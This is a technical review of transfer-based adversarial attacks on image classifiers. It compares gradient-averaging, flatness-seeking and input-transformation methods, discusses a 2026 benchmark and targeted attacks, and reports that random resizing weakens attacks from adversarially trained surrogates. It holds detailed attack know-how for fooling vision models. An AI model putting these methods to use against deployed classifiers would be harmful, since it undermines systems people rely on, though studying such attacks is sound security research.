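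| Attack | Gradients per step | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 34.3% |
| Variance tuning | 21 | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 54.6% |
| Gradient Relevance Attack | 21 | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% | 71.7% |

The three attacks rank in the same order as in the original papers. The relative gain is largest on ViT, where the Gradient Relevance Attack more than triples the success rate of MI-FGSM. Its white-box success rate is slightly lower, at 97.5% compared with 99.9%. Niu and colleagues obtained similar success rates of 11.8%, 31.3% and 45.3% on a vision transformer with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so the ranking looks reliable.

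It is less clear whether variance tuning is worth the extra computation. DI with momentum, which computes one gradient per step, averaged 50.9% on the same seven targets, less than four points behind variance tuning, which computes 21. On ResNet-50, Niu and colleagues measured 43.5 images per second for MI-FGSM and 4.7 for both variance tuning and the Gradient Relevance Attack.

### Why flat regions might transfer

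Wang and He said they wanted steadier updates that escape poor local optima. Later work has mostly explained neighbourhood sampling in terms of flatness. When the image changes a little, the loss stays high around a flat maximum but drops quickly around a sharp one. If the target's loss resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, an image at a flat maximum will probably still have a high loss on the target, while one at a sharp maximum may not.

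Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image favours plateaus because the average gradient is the gradient of the average loss around the image. The attack therefore climbs a smoothed loss surface in which narrow peaks have largely disappeared.

The two strongest gradient-based attacks in the benchmark both search for flat regions. PGN, which penalises the length of the gradient, reached 50.1% on ViT. MEF, which looks for images around which even the lowest loss is high, reached 68.4%. These results are consistent with the flatness account but do not isolate the effect of flatness, since the two attacks also differ from the others in how many gradients they compute and where they compute them.

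### Choosing the samples with the last gradient

Niu and colleagues argue that sampling in all directions makes the loss flat at the expense of making it high, because the averaged gradient does not point steadily towards the best part of a plateau. In their method, gradient-guided sampling, the noise decides only how far each pixel value moves. The direction comes from the gradient at the previous sample:

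x̂ᵢ = xₜ + |pᵢ| · sign(g̃ᵢ₋₁)

Here x̂ᵢ is the i-th sample, pᵢ is uniform noise of up to 32 per pixel value, and g̃ᵢ₋₁ is the gradient at the previous sample. The first sample uses random signs. If a pixel has a value of 100 and the noise is −20, ordinary sampling gives 80. With guided sampling, the pixel becomes 120 if its previous gradient was positive and 80 if it was negative. The attack averages the gradients from 20 samples, adds the result to the running total, and otherwise works like MI-FGSM.

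The samples are now on average 16 levels away from the current image in the directions given by the previous gradient, which is as far as the whole attack may move a pixel value from the original. The method therefore measures the gradient well ahead of the image instead of all around it. Niu and colleagues derived it from Nesterov's accelerated gradient, an optimisation method that also computes the gradient at a point ahead of the current one.

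They compared three ways of choosing the samples, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and eight targets, three of which were adversarially trained:

| Direction of each sample | Average success on the eight targets |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.7% |
| Sign of the sum of all earlier samples' gradients | 58.8% |
| Sign of the last sample's gradient | 79.9% |

All three methods use the same number of samples, so this comparison is stronger evidence than most in the field. Following the sum of the gradients did worse than random sampling. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the lasting influence of the first few samples, which keeps later samples in much the same direction. Following only the last gradient lets the direction keep changing.

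In the main experiment, guided sampling fooled the vision transformer on 60.2% of images, compared with 49.7% for PGN and 45.3% for the Gradient Relevance Attack. It ran at 4.9 images per second, about twice as fast as PGN. Replacing the Gradient Relevance Attack's random samples with guided ones raised that attack's average success rate over nine networks, including the surrogate, from 73.4% to 78.7%.

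Adding DI to guided sampling raised its average over the same nine networks from 82.1% to 90.1%, and adding TI raised it to 84.9%. Niu and colleagues present these results as improvements on DI alone (51.3%) and TI alone (40.8%). However, the combined attacks use 20 gradients per step, while DI and TI alone use one, so the smaller gains from adding DI or TI to guided sampling are more informative.

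Guided sampling does not always perform best. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it averaged 69.6% over six networks, while another sampling method, neighbourhood conditional sampling, averaged 70.4%. Targeted attacks also remain difficult. Guided sampling on ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on an average of 8.5% of images across the eight targets, compared with 1.5% for PGN.

### Misleadingly flat regions

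Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argue that attacks can settle in places that only seem flat. They distinguish two measures over all images x′ within a radius ξ of the adversarial image x:

- Zeroth-order flatness is the largest drop in the loss, max [J(x) − J(x′)].
- First-order flatness is the radius times the length of the steepest gradient, ξ · max ‖∇J(x′)‖₂.

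Lower values of either measure mean a flatter region. An attack that considers only loss differences can get stuck if it searches too small a radius. An attack that considers only gradients can stop on a small level patch surrounded by steep falls, which Zhang and colleagues call deceptive flatness. They propose minimising a weighted sum of both measures while raising the loss.

The second problem can arise only because attacks approximate first-order flatness. If every gradient within the radius is small, the loss cannot fall far anywhere in it, as an inequality in Zhang and colleagues' proof shows. A steep fall inside the radius would make the exact measure large. But an attack computes gradients at only a few points, so it can miss such a fall.

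They also prove an upper bound on how much worse the image can do on the target than on the surrogate. The bound includes a term for the difference between the two models' losses, which the attacker cannot measure or control. Flatness tightens the bound but cannot guarantee transfer if that term is large.

The attack draws 20 noisy images per step and computes four gradients for each, or 80 in total. The first, g₀, is at the noisy image. The second, g₁, is at a point slightly downhill, where the loss is lower. The third, g₂, is at a point where the gradient should be steeper, and the fourth, g₃, is slightly downhill from there. The attack combines them as follows:

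g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + λ · [β · (g₁ − g₀) + (1 − β) · (g₃ − g₂)]

The part in square brackets represents the two flatness measures. Zhang and colleagues added g₁, g₂ and g₃ separately because the attack lost strength in later steps without them, which they attribute to a change in the sign of the combined gradient. But they set β to 0.5 and λ to about 0.003, so the bracket changes the weight of each gradient by less than 0.2%. In practice, the attack almost exactly averages the gradients at 80 nearby points, most of them chosen to be unfavourable. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for checking the worse parts of the neighbourhood than for the particular flatness formula.

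With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack fooled Inception-v4 on 95.2% of images, compared with 90.5% for PGN, and a vision transformer on 56.7%, compared with 50.7%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it beat PGN on the vision transformer by only one point, 48.7% to 47.7%. In the corresponding test by Niu and colleagues, guided sampling beat PGN by more than ten points with a quarter as many gradients.

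Zhang and colleagues also tested a plain average of 20 noisy gradients with momentum. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it succeeded on an average of 61.4% of images across four undefended targets. Adding the three extra gradients per sample raised this to 71.5%, and a small change to the sampling raised it to 73.2%. The time per image rose from 0.62 to 2.43 seconds. They did not test the plain average with 80 samples, which would have matched the number of gradients, but the extra samples might not have helped much, since Zhu and colleagues found that success on ordinary networks levelled off after about 20.

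That plain average also outperformed several of the study's named attacks on the same four targets. Neighbourhood conditional sampling averaged 57.5%, and RAP, an attack that searches for the worst nearby point before each update, averaged 52.9%. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern for attacks that average over altered copies.

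## Stronger transformations and a comparison on equal terms

If plain averaging accounts for much of an attack's success, the choice of image copies to average over matters more. DI resizes and pads the whole image, TI approximates small shifts, and variance tuning adds noise. Since 2021, researchers have tried copies that differ far more from the original and from one another.

They expect such copies to improve transfer as long as the object stays recognisable, and *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) states this hypothesis explicitly. In the earlier model of a shared direction and a residual, more variety could make the gradients scatter more, so the attacker would have to average more of them. But it may also reduce the errors that all the copies share, which averaging cannot remove.

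### Measuring variety

Wang, Zhang and Zhang compared five attacks computed on ResNet-18 and tested on Inception-v3. They used LPIPS to measure how different the transformed copies looked from the 1,000 original images. TI changed the images least and succeeded on 57.4% of them. Scale invariance (SI), which averages over darkened copies, had an LPIPS distance of 0.48 and a success rate of 79.3%. Admix, which mixes a faint image from another category into each copy, had a distance of 0.73 and a success rate of 83.6%.

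However, TI computed one gradient per step, SI five and Admix 15, so the number of copies could also explain the same ranking. LPIPS also measured how much each copy differed from the original, not from the other copies. Twenty identical copies of a heavily altered image would therefore score highly, although 19 of them would be redundant.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, measured variety differently and got a very different order, with Admix's copies the least varied instead of the most. They measured how much each transformation changed a model's raw score for its top class, and the average change was 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI, 0.0004 for SI and −0.035 for Admix. DI transferred best in their experiments and Admix worst, so they too concluded that variety explains transfer. But Admix ranks last only because its change is negative. By absolute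 size, it would rank second.

A cleaner test would strengthen one kind of transformation and keep the number of copies fixed. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs...* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) did roughly this with resizing. Its method transforms every copy instead of leaving some unaltered, allows much larger sizes than DI does, and shrinks the padded frame back to the image's original size. For example, with a 500-pixel frame and a randomly drawn size of 400 pixels, the method enlarges a 299-pixel image to 400 pixels, adds 100 pixels of padding, and shrinks the whole frame to 299 pixels, which leaves the image itself 239 pixels wide.

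With one copy per step and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, widening the frame from 320 to 500 pixels lowered the black-box success of attacks without TI. With TI, success kept rising until the frame was about 520 pixels wide, so more variety helped only when the gradient was smoothed. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the stripes of zeros that resizing leaves in the gradient, which they think protect some of its information from TI's blur. They illustrate the idea with example images but do not measure how much information survives.

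### Several sizes at once

Their Diversity Ensemble Method (DEM) uses five such copies at every step, with frames 340, 380, 420, 460 and 500 pixels wide. Later papers describe it as averaging the gradients from these copies, but the original averages the logits and computes a single loss from the result:

l(x) = Σₖ ωₖ · l(T(x; Sₖ))

Here l stands for the surrogate's logits, Sₖ is the width of frame k, and the weights ωₖ add up to one. Both versions pass all five copies through the surrogate, but they can weight the copies very differently.

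Suppose there are only two classes and two copies. On one copy, the true label's logit is 6 higher than the wrong label's, and on the other it is 2 lower. The cross-entropy gradient for each copy is proportional to the probability the surrogate assigns to the wrong label, which is about 0.002 for the first copy and 0.88 for the second. If the attacker averages the gradients, the copy that already fools the surrogate gets more than 350 times the weight of the other. If the attacker averages the logits, the true label leads by 2, and both copies get the same weight of 0.12. Averaging logits keeps the attack working on copies that the surrogate still classifies correctly.

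With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DI with TI and momentum succeeded on an average of 41.8% of images across six defended models. Replacing DI with a single copy of the stronger resizing raised this to 52.0% without computing any additional gradients, and using five sizes raised it to 63.9%. Combining TI with SI's five darkened copies averaged 41.3%. Resizing the image therefore helped much more than darkening it, at least with TI and against these models.

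### A different change for each block

DEM still applies one transformation to the whole image. The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which Wang, Zhang and Zhang introduced to test their hypothesis, cuts the image at random positions into a 3 × 3 grid and transforms each block separately. It might darken one block and turn another upside down. Even two options per block give 512 possible images, compared with two when the same options are applied to the whole image.

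The blocks keep their places in the grid, hence the name. Wang, Zhang and Zhang define an image's structure as the relative positions of its blocks' centres, and argue that people and models can recognise the object as long as this arrangement stays the same. In a picture of a dog, for instance, the body stays between the head and the tail. The method rotates blocks only by 180 degrees so that no pixels fall outside the block.

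The chain rule applies to each block separately. Halving a block's brightness halves the gradient passed back to the original image, and the gradient from an upside-down block is turned back upright. The attacker averages the gradients from 20 such copies and adds the result to MI-FGSM's running total.

Wang, Zhang and Zhang say that this averaging is necessary because heavily altered copies make the gradient unstable. They note that earlier attacks had also needed more copies as their transformations grew stronger, from one for DI to 20 for SSA, which changes the strength of different frequencies in the image. Their reason is similar to the one behind Gradient Refining. If block-by-block changes quadrupled the variance of a single gradient, averaging over 20 copies would leave as much random error as averaging over five milder copies.

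A later attack, Block Shuffle and Rotation (BSR), transfers about as well as SIA even though it rearranges the blocks, which is evidence against the idea that they must stay in place. BSR uses fewer, larger blocks, so the parts of the object may remain recognisable, and this may matter more than preserving the overall layout.

### Learning which transformations to use

SIA chooses its transformations at random. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the best choice depends on the image and changes during the attack. They tried five operations on five images, computing the attack on ResNet-18 and counting how many of nine other models it fooled. Shuffling worked best in a one-step attack, but cropping was the better first operation in a two-step attack. Ten steps with five operations allow 5¹⁰ (almost ten million)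 sequences, which is too many to test, and an attacker cannot see which sequence works on the target.

Their attack, Learning to Transform (L2T), therefore adjusts its choices using the surrogate alone. It has 100 candidate operations, ten versions each of ten types, and gives each a probability. One step works as follows:

1. The attack draws ten combinations of two operations and applies each combination to the current image.
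2. It averages the ten gradients and updates the image as MI-FGSM does.
3. It computes the surrogate's loss on transformed copies of the new image.
4. It raises the probabilities of the operations it used, by more if the loss was high.

The probability of a combination is the product of its operations' probabilities. Suppose operation A has a probability of 0.02, operation B has a probability of 0.01, and the surrogate's loss on a copy that combines them is 5. The gradient for A is the loss times B's probability, or 0.05, and the gradient for B is the loss times A's probability, or 0.1. With the paper's learning rate of 0.01, A's probability rises to 0.0205 and B's to 0.011. A loss of 10 would have doubled both increases.

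This rule favours transformations under which the surrogate is badly wrong. That is reasonable if the perturbation fools the surrogate, but a transformation that destroys the object also raises the loss. The rule does not distinguish between the two cases, so the attacker has to exclude destructive operations.

With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, using two operations instead of one raised average success from 80.9% to 89.0%, while using five added only 2.3 points more. Increasing the number of copies per step from one to 20 raised success from 75.7% to 91.1%, and using 50 added only 1.5 points more. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used ten copies in their main experiments but recommend 20.

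They also report that L2T did 31 to 39 percentage points better than random choice, depending on the surrogate. Such a large gain is hard to reconcile with how small the updates appear to be. An attack that makes 20 draws per step from 100 roughly equally likely operations uses each one only about twice in ten steps. Increases like those in the example would therefore change most probabilities only slightly. Either the updates are larger than the formula suggests, or the random version differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of copies. A convincing control would draw the same number of two-operation combinations and leave the probabilities fixed.

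### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Spatial Invariance Diversity (SID), from 2025, returns to resizing and padding and adds changes within the image. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, shrink the image by between 0.5% and 10% and place it at a random position. They also flip it at random and divide it into four blocks. They blend each block, with a 50% chance, with a small copy of the whole image, so the object appears in several places.

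They gave SID the same number of copies as three earlier attacks. These are the success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and momentum in every attack:

| Attack | Copies per step | Average of four convolutional targets | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 65.0% | 23.8% |
| SSA | 20 | 84.3% | 39.2% |
| SIA | 20 | 92.9% | 46.4% |
| BSR | 20 | 92.4% | 47.0% |
| SID | 20 | 94.7% | 58.1% |

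SIA and SSA both use 20 copies, so extra copies cannot explain SIA's advantage. SID adds only about two points on the convolutional targets, where there was little room for improvement, but more than 11 on the vision transformer. Zhou and colleagues also tested their resizing and placement without the blending against DI, using the same number of copies for both. Their version transferred better, so DI's use of a single copy does not fully explain its disadvantage here.

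FRO, a 2026 attack by Liu and colleagues, combines a local and a global distortion. The local one cuts the image into strips at random points and stretches some while squeezing others. In a 224-pixel image, an 80-pixel strip might grow to 90 pixels while the remaining 144 shrink to 134. The global one then tilts the whole image as if it were viewed from an angle. The distortions are meant to change how a network's early layers respond, in line with the argument that copies with similar early responses add little.

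Liu and colleagues compared FRO with five other attacks, including SIA and SID, using 21 copies for each. Across five surrogates, FRO had the highest success rate in 31 of 51 black-box comparisons. When the attacker could choose the best surrogate for each target, FRO came first on six of 11 targets. Some of its losses were narrow, such as 98.8% against 99.0% on ResNet-18. The choice of surrogate still mattered, as FRO transferred better to seven of the targets from the small ResNet-18 than from ResNet-101. In tests with 10 to 101 copies, more copies generally helped, but the gain varied by attack.

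### The 2026 benchmark

These studies use different surrogates, targets and competing methods, so their results are hard to combine. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests more than a hundred attacks under common settings. It uses 1,000 images with true labels and, for targeted attacks, target labels. Wang and colleagues resized the images to 224 × 224 and computed most attacks on ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 16 and ten steps of size 1.6. Transformation attacks build on MI-FGSM unless they change the optimisation procedure.

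The table gives results for six transformation attacks. The best of them, OPS, combines many transformations with random perturbations of the image. The last column is the average over the seven undefended targets, because the benchmark's own average also includes the surrogate and five defences. The numbers of copies come from the original attacks or from later descriptions of their settings, since the benchmark paper refers readers to its code for them.

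| Attack | Copies per step | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 1 | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% | 50.9% |
| TI | 1 (smoothed gradient) | 57.9% | 38.9% | 15.3% | 19.0% | 31.1% |
| DEM | 5 | 93.1% | 91.0% | 48.2% | 71.4% | 76.4% |
| SIA | 20 | 94.3% | 83.1% | 50.0% | 83.6% | 81.0% |
| L2T | 10 (20 recommended) | 95.1% | 90.7% | 63.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
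| OPS | Not stated | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 96.5% |

TI averaged about three points less than MI-FGSM alone, which reached 34.3%. The smoothing made almost no difference on VGG-16 but lowered the score by nine points on Swin, as one might expect of a method designed for defended models.

DEM does unusually well for an early attack that uses only five copies. Wang and colleagues point out that several later attacks also use multiple copies but don't beat it. On the undefended targets, nine of the 15 attacks listed after DEM have lower averages. Admix averages 61.1% and SSA 75.6%, although their original versions use 15 and 20 copies. Three others do worse than DI, including an attack that trains a network to find the transformations most likely to remove the adversarial effect.

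Wang and colleagues blame weak comparisons. Researchers who test a new attack only against DI with one copy, for example, can report a large gain without checking whether DEM would have done better. SIA beats DEM by less than five points on average and does worse on Inception-v3, so the advantage of transforming blocks separately depends on the target model.

OPS is far ahead of every other transformation attack in the benchmark, but it is unclear how much of its lead comes from its transformations. When Liu and colleagues tested OPS and other attacks with 21 copies each, FRO came first more often than OPS. The two rankings do not contradict each other, because the benchmark does not include FRO and the surrogates differ. But they suggest that OPS should be compared with the other attacks at several fixed numbers of copies.

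### Comparisons across categories

Wang and colleagues also object to comparing a new transformation attack with gradient-based attacks such as variance tuning. Transformation attacks often do better, so beating a gradient-based attack may be weak evidence that a particular transformation is good. The two kinds can also be combined. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within a category and testing separately how well attacks from different categories work together.

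However, the boundaries between categories are not fixed. Variance tuning is listed as a gradient-based attack in the benchmark, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues class it as an input transformation because it adds noise to copies of the image. An attacker with limited computation also has to choose between, say, 20 noisy copies and 20 resized ones. Comparing the two is fair if both use the same number of gradients and the same base attack.

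The benchmark gives every attack the same perturbation limit, images and number of steps, but not the same number of copies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks succeed by using extra computation, and ask future papers to report how much they use. They also recommend using updated network weights, which are more robust, and saving adversarial images in an ordinary format before testing them. Some studies instead test unrounded pixel values that a normal image file could not hold.

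### DI with equal numbers of copies

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did give each attack the same number of copies, five per step, when they compared DI with TI, SI, Admix and the noisy copies of variance tuning. They left out momentum and other additions, and used 5,000 ImageNet images that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. DI and TI transferred best, although they were the oldest of the five. TI must have used actual shifts here, because smoothing a single gradient involves no copies. This would fit the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that shifting works better than smoothing, and may explain why TI did so much better than in the 2026 benchmark.

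Unequal settings can reverse the result of a comparison. In attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 noisy copies succeeded on 68.6% of images, and DI with a single copy succeeded on 65.4%. When DI also used 20 copies, it succeeded on 76.5%.

In the broader comparison on ResNet-50, DI was the best of the five attacks on each of four undefended targets. It averaged 76.2%, compared with 72.7% for variance tuning, 72.6% for TI, 67.7% for SI and 62.5% for Admix. Variance tuning beat TI on Inception-v3 and the vision transformer, so the evidence for DI's lead is stronger than the evidence that both spatial transformations, DI and TI, always beat the other attacks.

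DI therefore holds up against its early successors, but this result is narrower than the paper's claim that DI outperforms all later attacks of its kind. The newest transformation attack in the comparison dates from 2021, and neither DEM nor SIA is included. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better resizing scheme can beat DI even when both use the same number of copies. DEM can be seen as a stronger form of DI, and its success supports the idea behind DI more than it supports DI's original settings.

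The number of steps can also distort comparisons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks with momentum levelled off within ten steps and sometimes got worse afterwards, while other kinds of attack needed more steps to reach their best. In the L2T experiments, which all included momentum, Admix stayed at about 71% after the tenth step while L2T rose from 89.5% to 94.8%, so a ten-step test would have understated the difference between them.

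Attacks with the same perturbation limit can differ in how visibly they change an image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared the images using five measures of visual quality and a user study. By the five measures, almost all the transfer attacks altered the images more noticeably than a plain iterative attack with the same limit. Better transfer may therefore come partly from more visible perturbations.

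### Targeted attacks

A targeted attack needs features that other models associate with the chosen label. Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for targeted attacks instead of ten. They do not include DI in this part of the benchmark. The most similar method in this part is object-based diverse input (ODI), which pastes the image onto random three-dimensional objects and varies the viewpoint and lighting.

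The table compares two attacks designed for specific target labels, ODI and Everywhere, with three designed for untargeted use. Everywhere divides the image into small regions and joins them so that the attack covers all the parts a model might use. Each average covers the same seven undefended target models as before.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate), targeted | ViT, targeted | Swin, targeted | Average of seven, targeted | Average of seven, untargeted |
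|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODI | 98.8% | 5.4% | 16.9% | 21.9% | Not tested |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 54.0% | Not tested |
| BSR | 100.0% | 4.4% | 29.2% | 27.0% | 84.5% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 77.6% | 85.5% |
| OPS | 84.4% | 13.0% | 24.8% | 23.7% | 96.5% |

In Wang and colleagues' results, L2T beats Everywhere on all seven undefended targets, which contradicts their claim that Everywhere is the best targeted transformation attack. ODI also falls behind BSR and OPS, so the results give little support to their claim that specially designed attacks generally do better than adapted ones.

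Untargeted success does not reliably predict targeted success. BSR and L2T are almost equal in the untargeted test but more than 50 points apart in the targeted one, and OPS drops from first place to well behind L2T. OPS also fools its own surrogate less often than the others, so its heavy transformations may make it harder to build up the features of a particular class. Huang had encountered a similar problem in the 2017 competition.

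Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that targeted MI-FGSM never exceeded 3% and got worse with more steps. A variant that computes each gradient slightly ahead of the current image, in the direction of the previous gradient, reached an average of 9.4%. They left targeted tests of DI and the other transformations to future work.

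## When random resizing weakens the attack

Nearly all the single-surrogate attacks described so far used normally trained networks. Jiang and Chen used the same attack with a robust surrogate, a network trained on adversarial examples, and found that DI lowered black-box success instead of raising it. They call this the Scissors Effect because the curves for the two kinds of surrogate move apart like blades as the probability of resizing increases.

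### Why attackers use robust surrogates

In the usual form of adversarial training, each step computes a perturbation that raises the network's own loss and then trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. Allowing larger perturbations generally makes the network more robust but somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, found that slightly robust surrogates are much better for targeted attacks. They ran 300-step attacks with a perturbation limit of 16 on versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of their adversarial training. They measured that strength by the length of the training perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes when pixel values run from 0 to 1. VGG-16 gave the chosen label on 40.0% of images with the standard ResNet-50 as surrogate,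 78.8% with a training length of 0.1, and 62.4% with a length of 1. On a vision transformer, the same three surrogates reached 3.9%, 33.4% and 36.0%. The attack's own perturbations can be more than 200 times as long as the 0.1 used in training.

Springer and colleagues think that slightly robust networks rely on features that many networks share. They suggest that more robust networks ignore fragile features that undefended targets still use, so an attack computed on them does not alter those features.

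*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the same rise and fall by smoothness and gradient similarity. Smoothness is how slowly the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Near a minimum of the loss, a perturbation of length d can raise the loss by about ½σd², where σ is the largest curvature. Adversarial training penalises this increase in loss, so it reduces the curvature and makes the network smoother. In the paper's measurements, smoothness improved quickly at small training limits and then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept falling, so transfer improved at first and later declined.

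This account suggests that DI might do little for a robust surrogate, because averaging over altered copies smooths the gradient, and adversarial training may already have smoothed it.

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a plain iterative attack using a robust Swin-B transformer as the surrogate averaged 78.5% across four targets, without techniques designed to improve transfer. The paper concludes that the usual test conditions are permissive enough to overstate how well attacks transfer.

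### The same attack on two surrogates

In their main experiment, Jiang and Chen ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation limit of 16. Both surrogates were ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one adversarially trained with a limit of 4. DI transformed the image at every step and shrank it by at most 10%. None of the four targets had any defence:

| Target | Standard surrogate, no DI | Standard surrogate, DI | Robust surrogate, no DI | Robust surrogate, DI |
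|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9% | 49.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Swin-B | 40.9% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| Average | 44.0% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 65.7% |

DI improved transfer from the standard surrogate by a similar amount on every target, but reduced transfer from the robust surrogate by 5 to 16 points, depending on the target. All eight changes remained distinguishable from zero when Jiang and Chen resampled the images. DI narrowed the gap between the two surrogates, but the robust one still transferred better.

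The robust surrogate's lead depends on the perturbation limit. When Jiang and Chen lowered the limit to 4, the robust surrogate reached 34.9% without DI and 32.0% with it, while the standard surrogate reached 32.5% and 47.1%. With each surrogate at its better setting, the robust one leads by 17 points at a limit of 16 but trails by 12 at a limit of 4. One likely reason is that a robust network often withstands perturbations within the limit it was trained on, so the attack may fail even on the surrogate.

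This may help explain why two other studies seem to disagree. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used a limit of 16 and found that adversarially trained surrogates transferred better to every kind of target. Undefended targets kept an average accuracy of 26.6% under attacks from these surrogates and 32.9% under attacks from standard ones. For adversarially trained targets, the figures were 13.2% and 48.1%. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used a limit of 4 and also found that robust surrogates were better against robust targets, by an average of 6.4 points. But standard surrogates were better against an undefended ResNet-50, by 35.2 points.

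The studies therefore conflict only on undefended targets. They differ in more than the limit, because Djilani and colleagues chose a highly robust surrogate. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the advantage of adversarial training grew with the limit. In their tests on a small subset of ImageNet, adversarial training raised success on VGG-16 from 11.2% to 14.7% at a limit of 4 and from 61.7% to 96.5% at a limit of 16.

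Among defended models, attacks made on a more robust surrogate do not reliably transfer better. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and took surrogates from every part of the ranking. Across nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer success ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. All the surrogates had some defence, so this test does not show how they compare with standard networks.

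### How much adversarial training reverses the effect

A comparison of two surrogates cannot show where the effect changes sign. Jiang and Chen therefore used six versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the limit used for adversarial training, and tested each on 500 images:

| Training limit | Swin-B, no DI | Swin-B, DI | Change on Swin-B | Change on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 | +16.0 |
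| 0.5 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 | −5.7 |
| 4 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 | −7.4 |
| 8 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 | −9.7 |

On Swin-B, DI was already harmful at the smallest training limit, half a brightness level. On ViT-B, it had no clear effect until the limit reached 2, when it became harmful. A small amount of adversarial training was enough to cancel DI's benefit for both models.

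In the column without DI, success peaks when the surrogate is slightly robust, as Springer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also found. Training with a limit of 0.5 more than doubles success on Swin-B, a much larger gain than DI gives the standard surrogate. Much of the reason DI lowers success on Swin-B by fewer percentage points after a training limit of 2 is that success without DI is also falling. As a share of the success rate without DI, the loss is 16% at a limit of 2, 18% at 4 and 15% at 8.

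The result also holds beyond this family of networks. DI lowered success for five robust surrogates trained with four different methods, by 4.5 to 18.7 points on the nine pairs where surrogate and target had different architectures. Similarity between surrogate and target does not explain the effect, because when both were versions of ResNet-50, DI lowered a robust surrogate's success against a standard target by 11.6 points but raised a standard surrogate's success against robust targets by about one point.

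### Ten attacks with and without DI

Jiang and Chen also added DI to ten attacks, including variance tuning, the Gradient Relevance Attack, Admix, SIA and BSR, with Swin-B as the target. On the robust surrogate, DI lowered the success rate of all ten, by 0.6 to 15.6 points. On the standard surrogate, it raised the success rate of nine by 0.2 to 1.9 points and lowered SSA's by 0.6 points.

The ten results are less independent than they look, because the attacks share images, surrogates and much of their design. Jiang and Chen estimate that they carry about as much information as four or five independent tests. The overall direction is still clear on both surrogates and was the same on a second target. Individually, however, only four of the ten changes on each surrogate are distinguishable from zero on Swin-B.

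The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In this comparison, DI changed the success of MI-FGSM by −1.7 points on the robust surrogate and +0.2 on the standard one. In the main experiment, with the same surrogates and target, the changes were −13.1 and +13.2. Jiang and Chen used a different software library for the ten attacks, with different defaults for the number of steps, step size and image preparation. They warn against comparing levels between the two sets of results, but the gap is so large that a figure such as "ten points of harm" applies only to one implementation.

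SSA, which alters the frequencies in the image, had the largest loss on the robust surrogate. Jiang and Chen suspected that it makes the gradient steadier and so leaves DI even less noise to remove. They recorded this prediction before testing it, but SSA made the gradient less steady on every surrogate they tried, so why it combines poorly with DI remains unexplained.

### Resizing and shifting separately

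To separate the two parts of DI, Jiang and Chen tested resizing and shifting alone and together, with two standard surrogates, four robust ones and three targets. They enlarged the image in this test, because in the shrinking version there is room for a shift only if the image has already shrunk. These are the average success rates:

| Transformation | Standard surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|
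| None | 47.3% | 73.5% |
| Resizing only | 53.0% | 64.0% |
| Shifting only | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| Both | 60.2% | 61.5% |

On the robust surrogates, resizing lowers success by an average of 9.7 points (9.5 without shifting and 9.9 with it). This is about four times the effect of shifting, which lowers success by an average of 2.3 points (2.1 without resizing and 2.5 with it). On the standard surrogates, both changes raise success, and shifting raises it about twice as much as resizing.

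On standard surrogates, shifting alone provides about three quarters of the gain from shifting and resizing together, and it weakens attacks from robust surrogates by only two points. An attacker who didn't know how a surrogate was trained would therefore risk little by using shifts without resizing.

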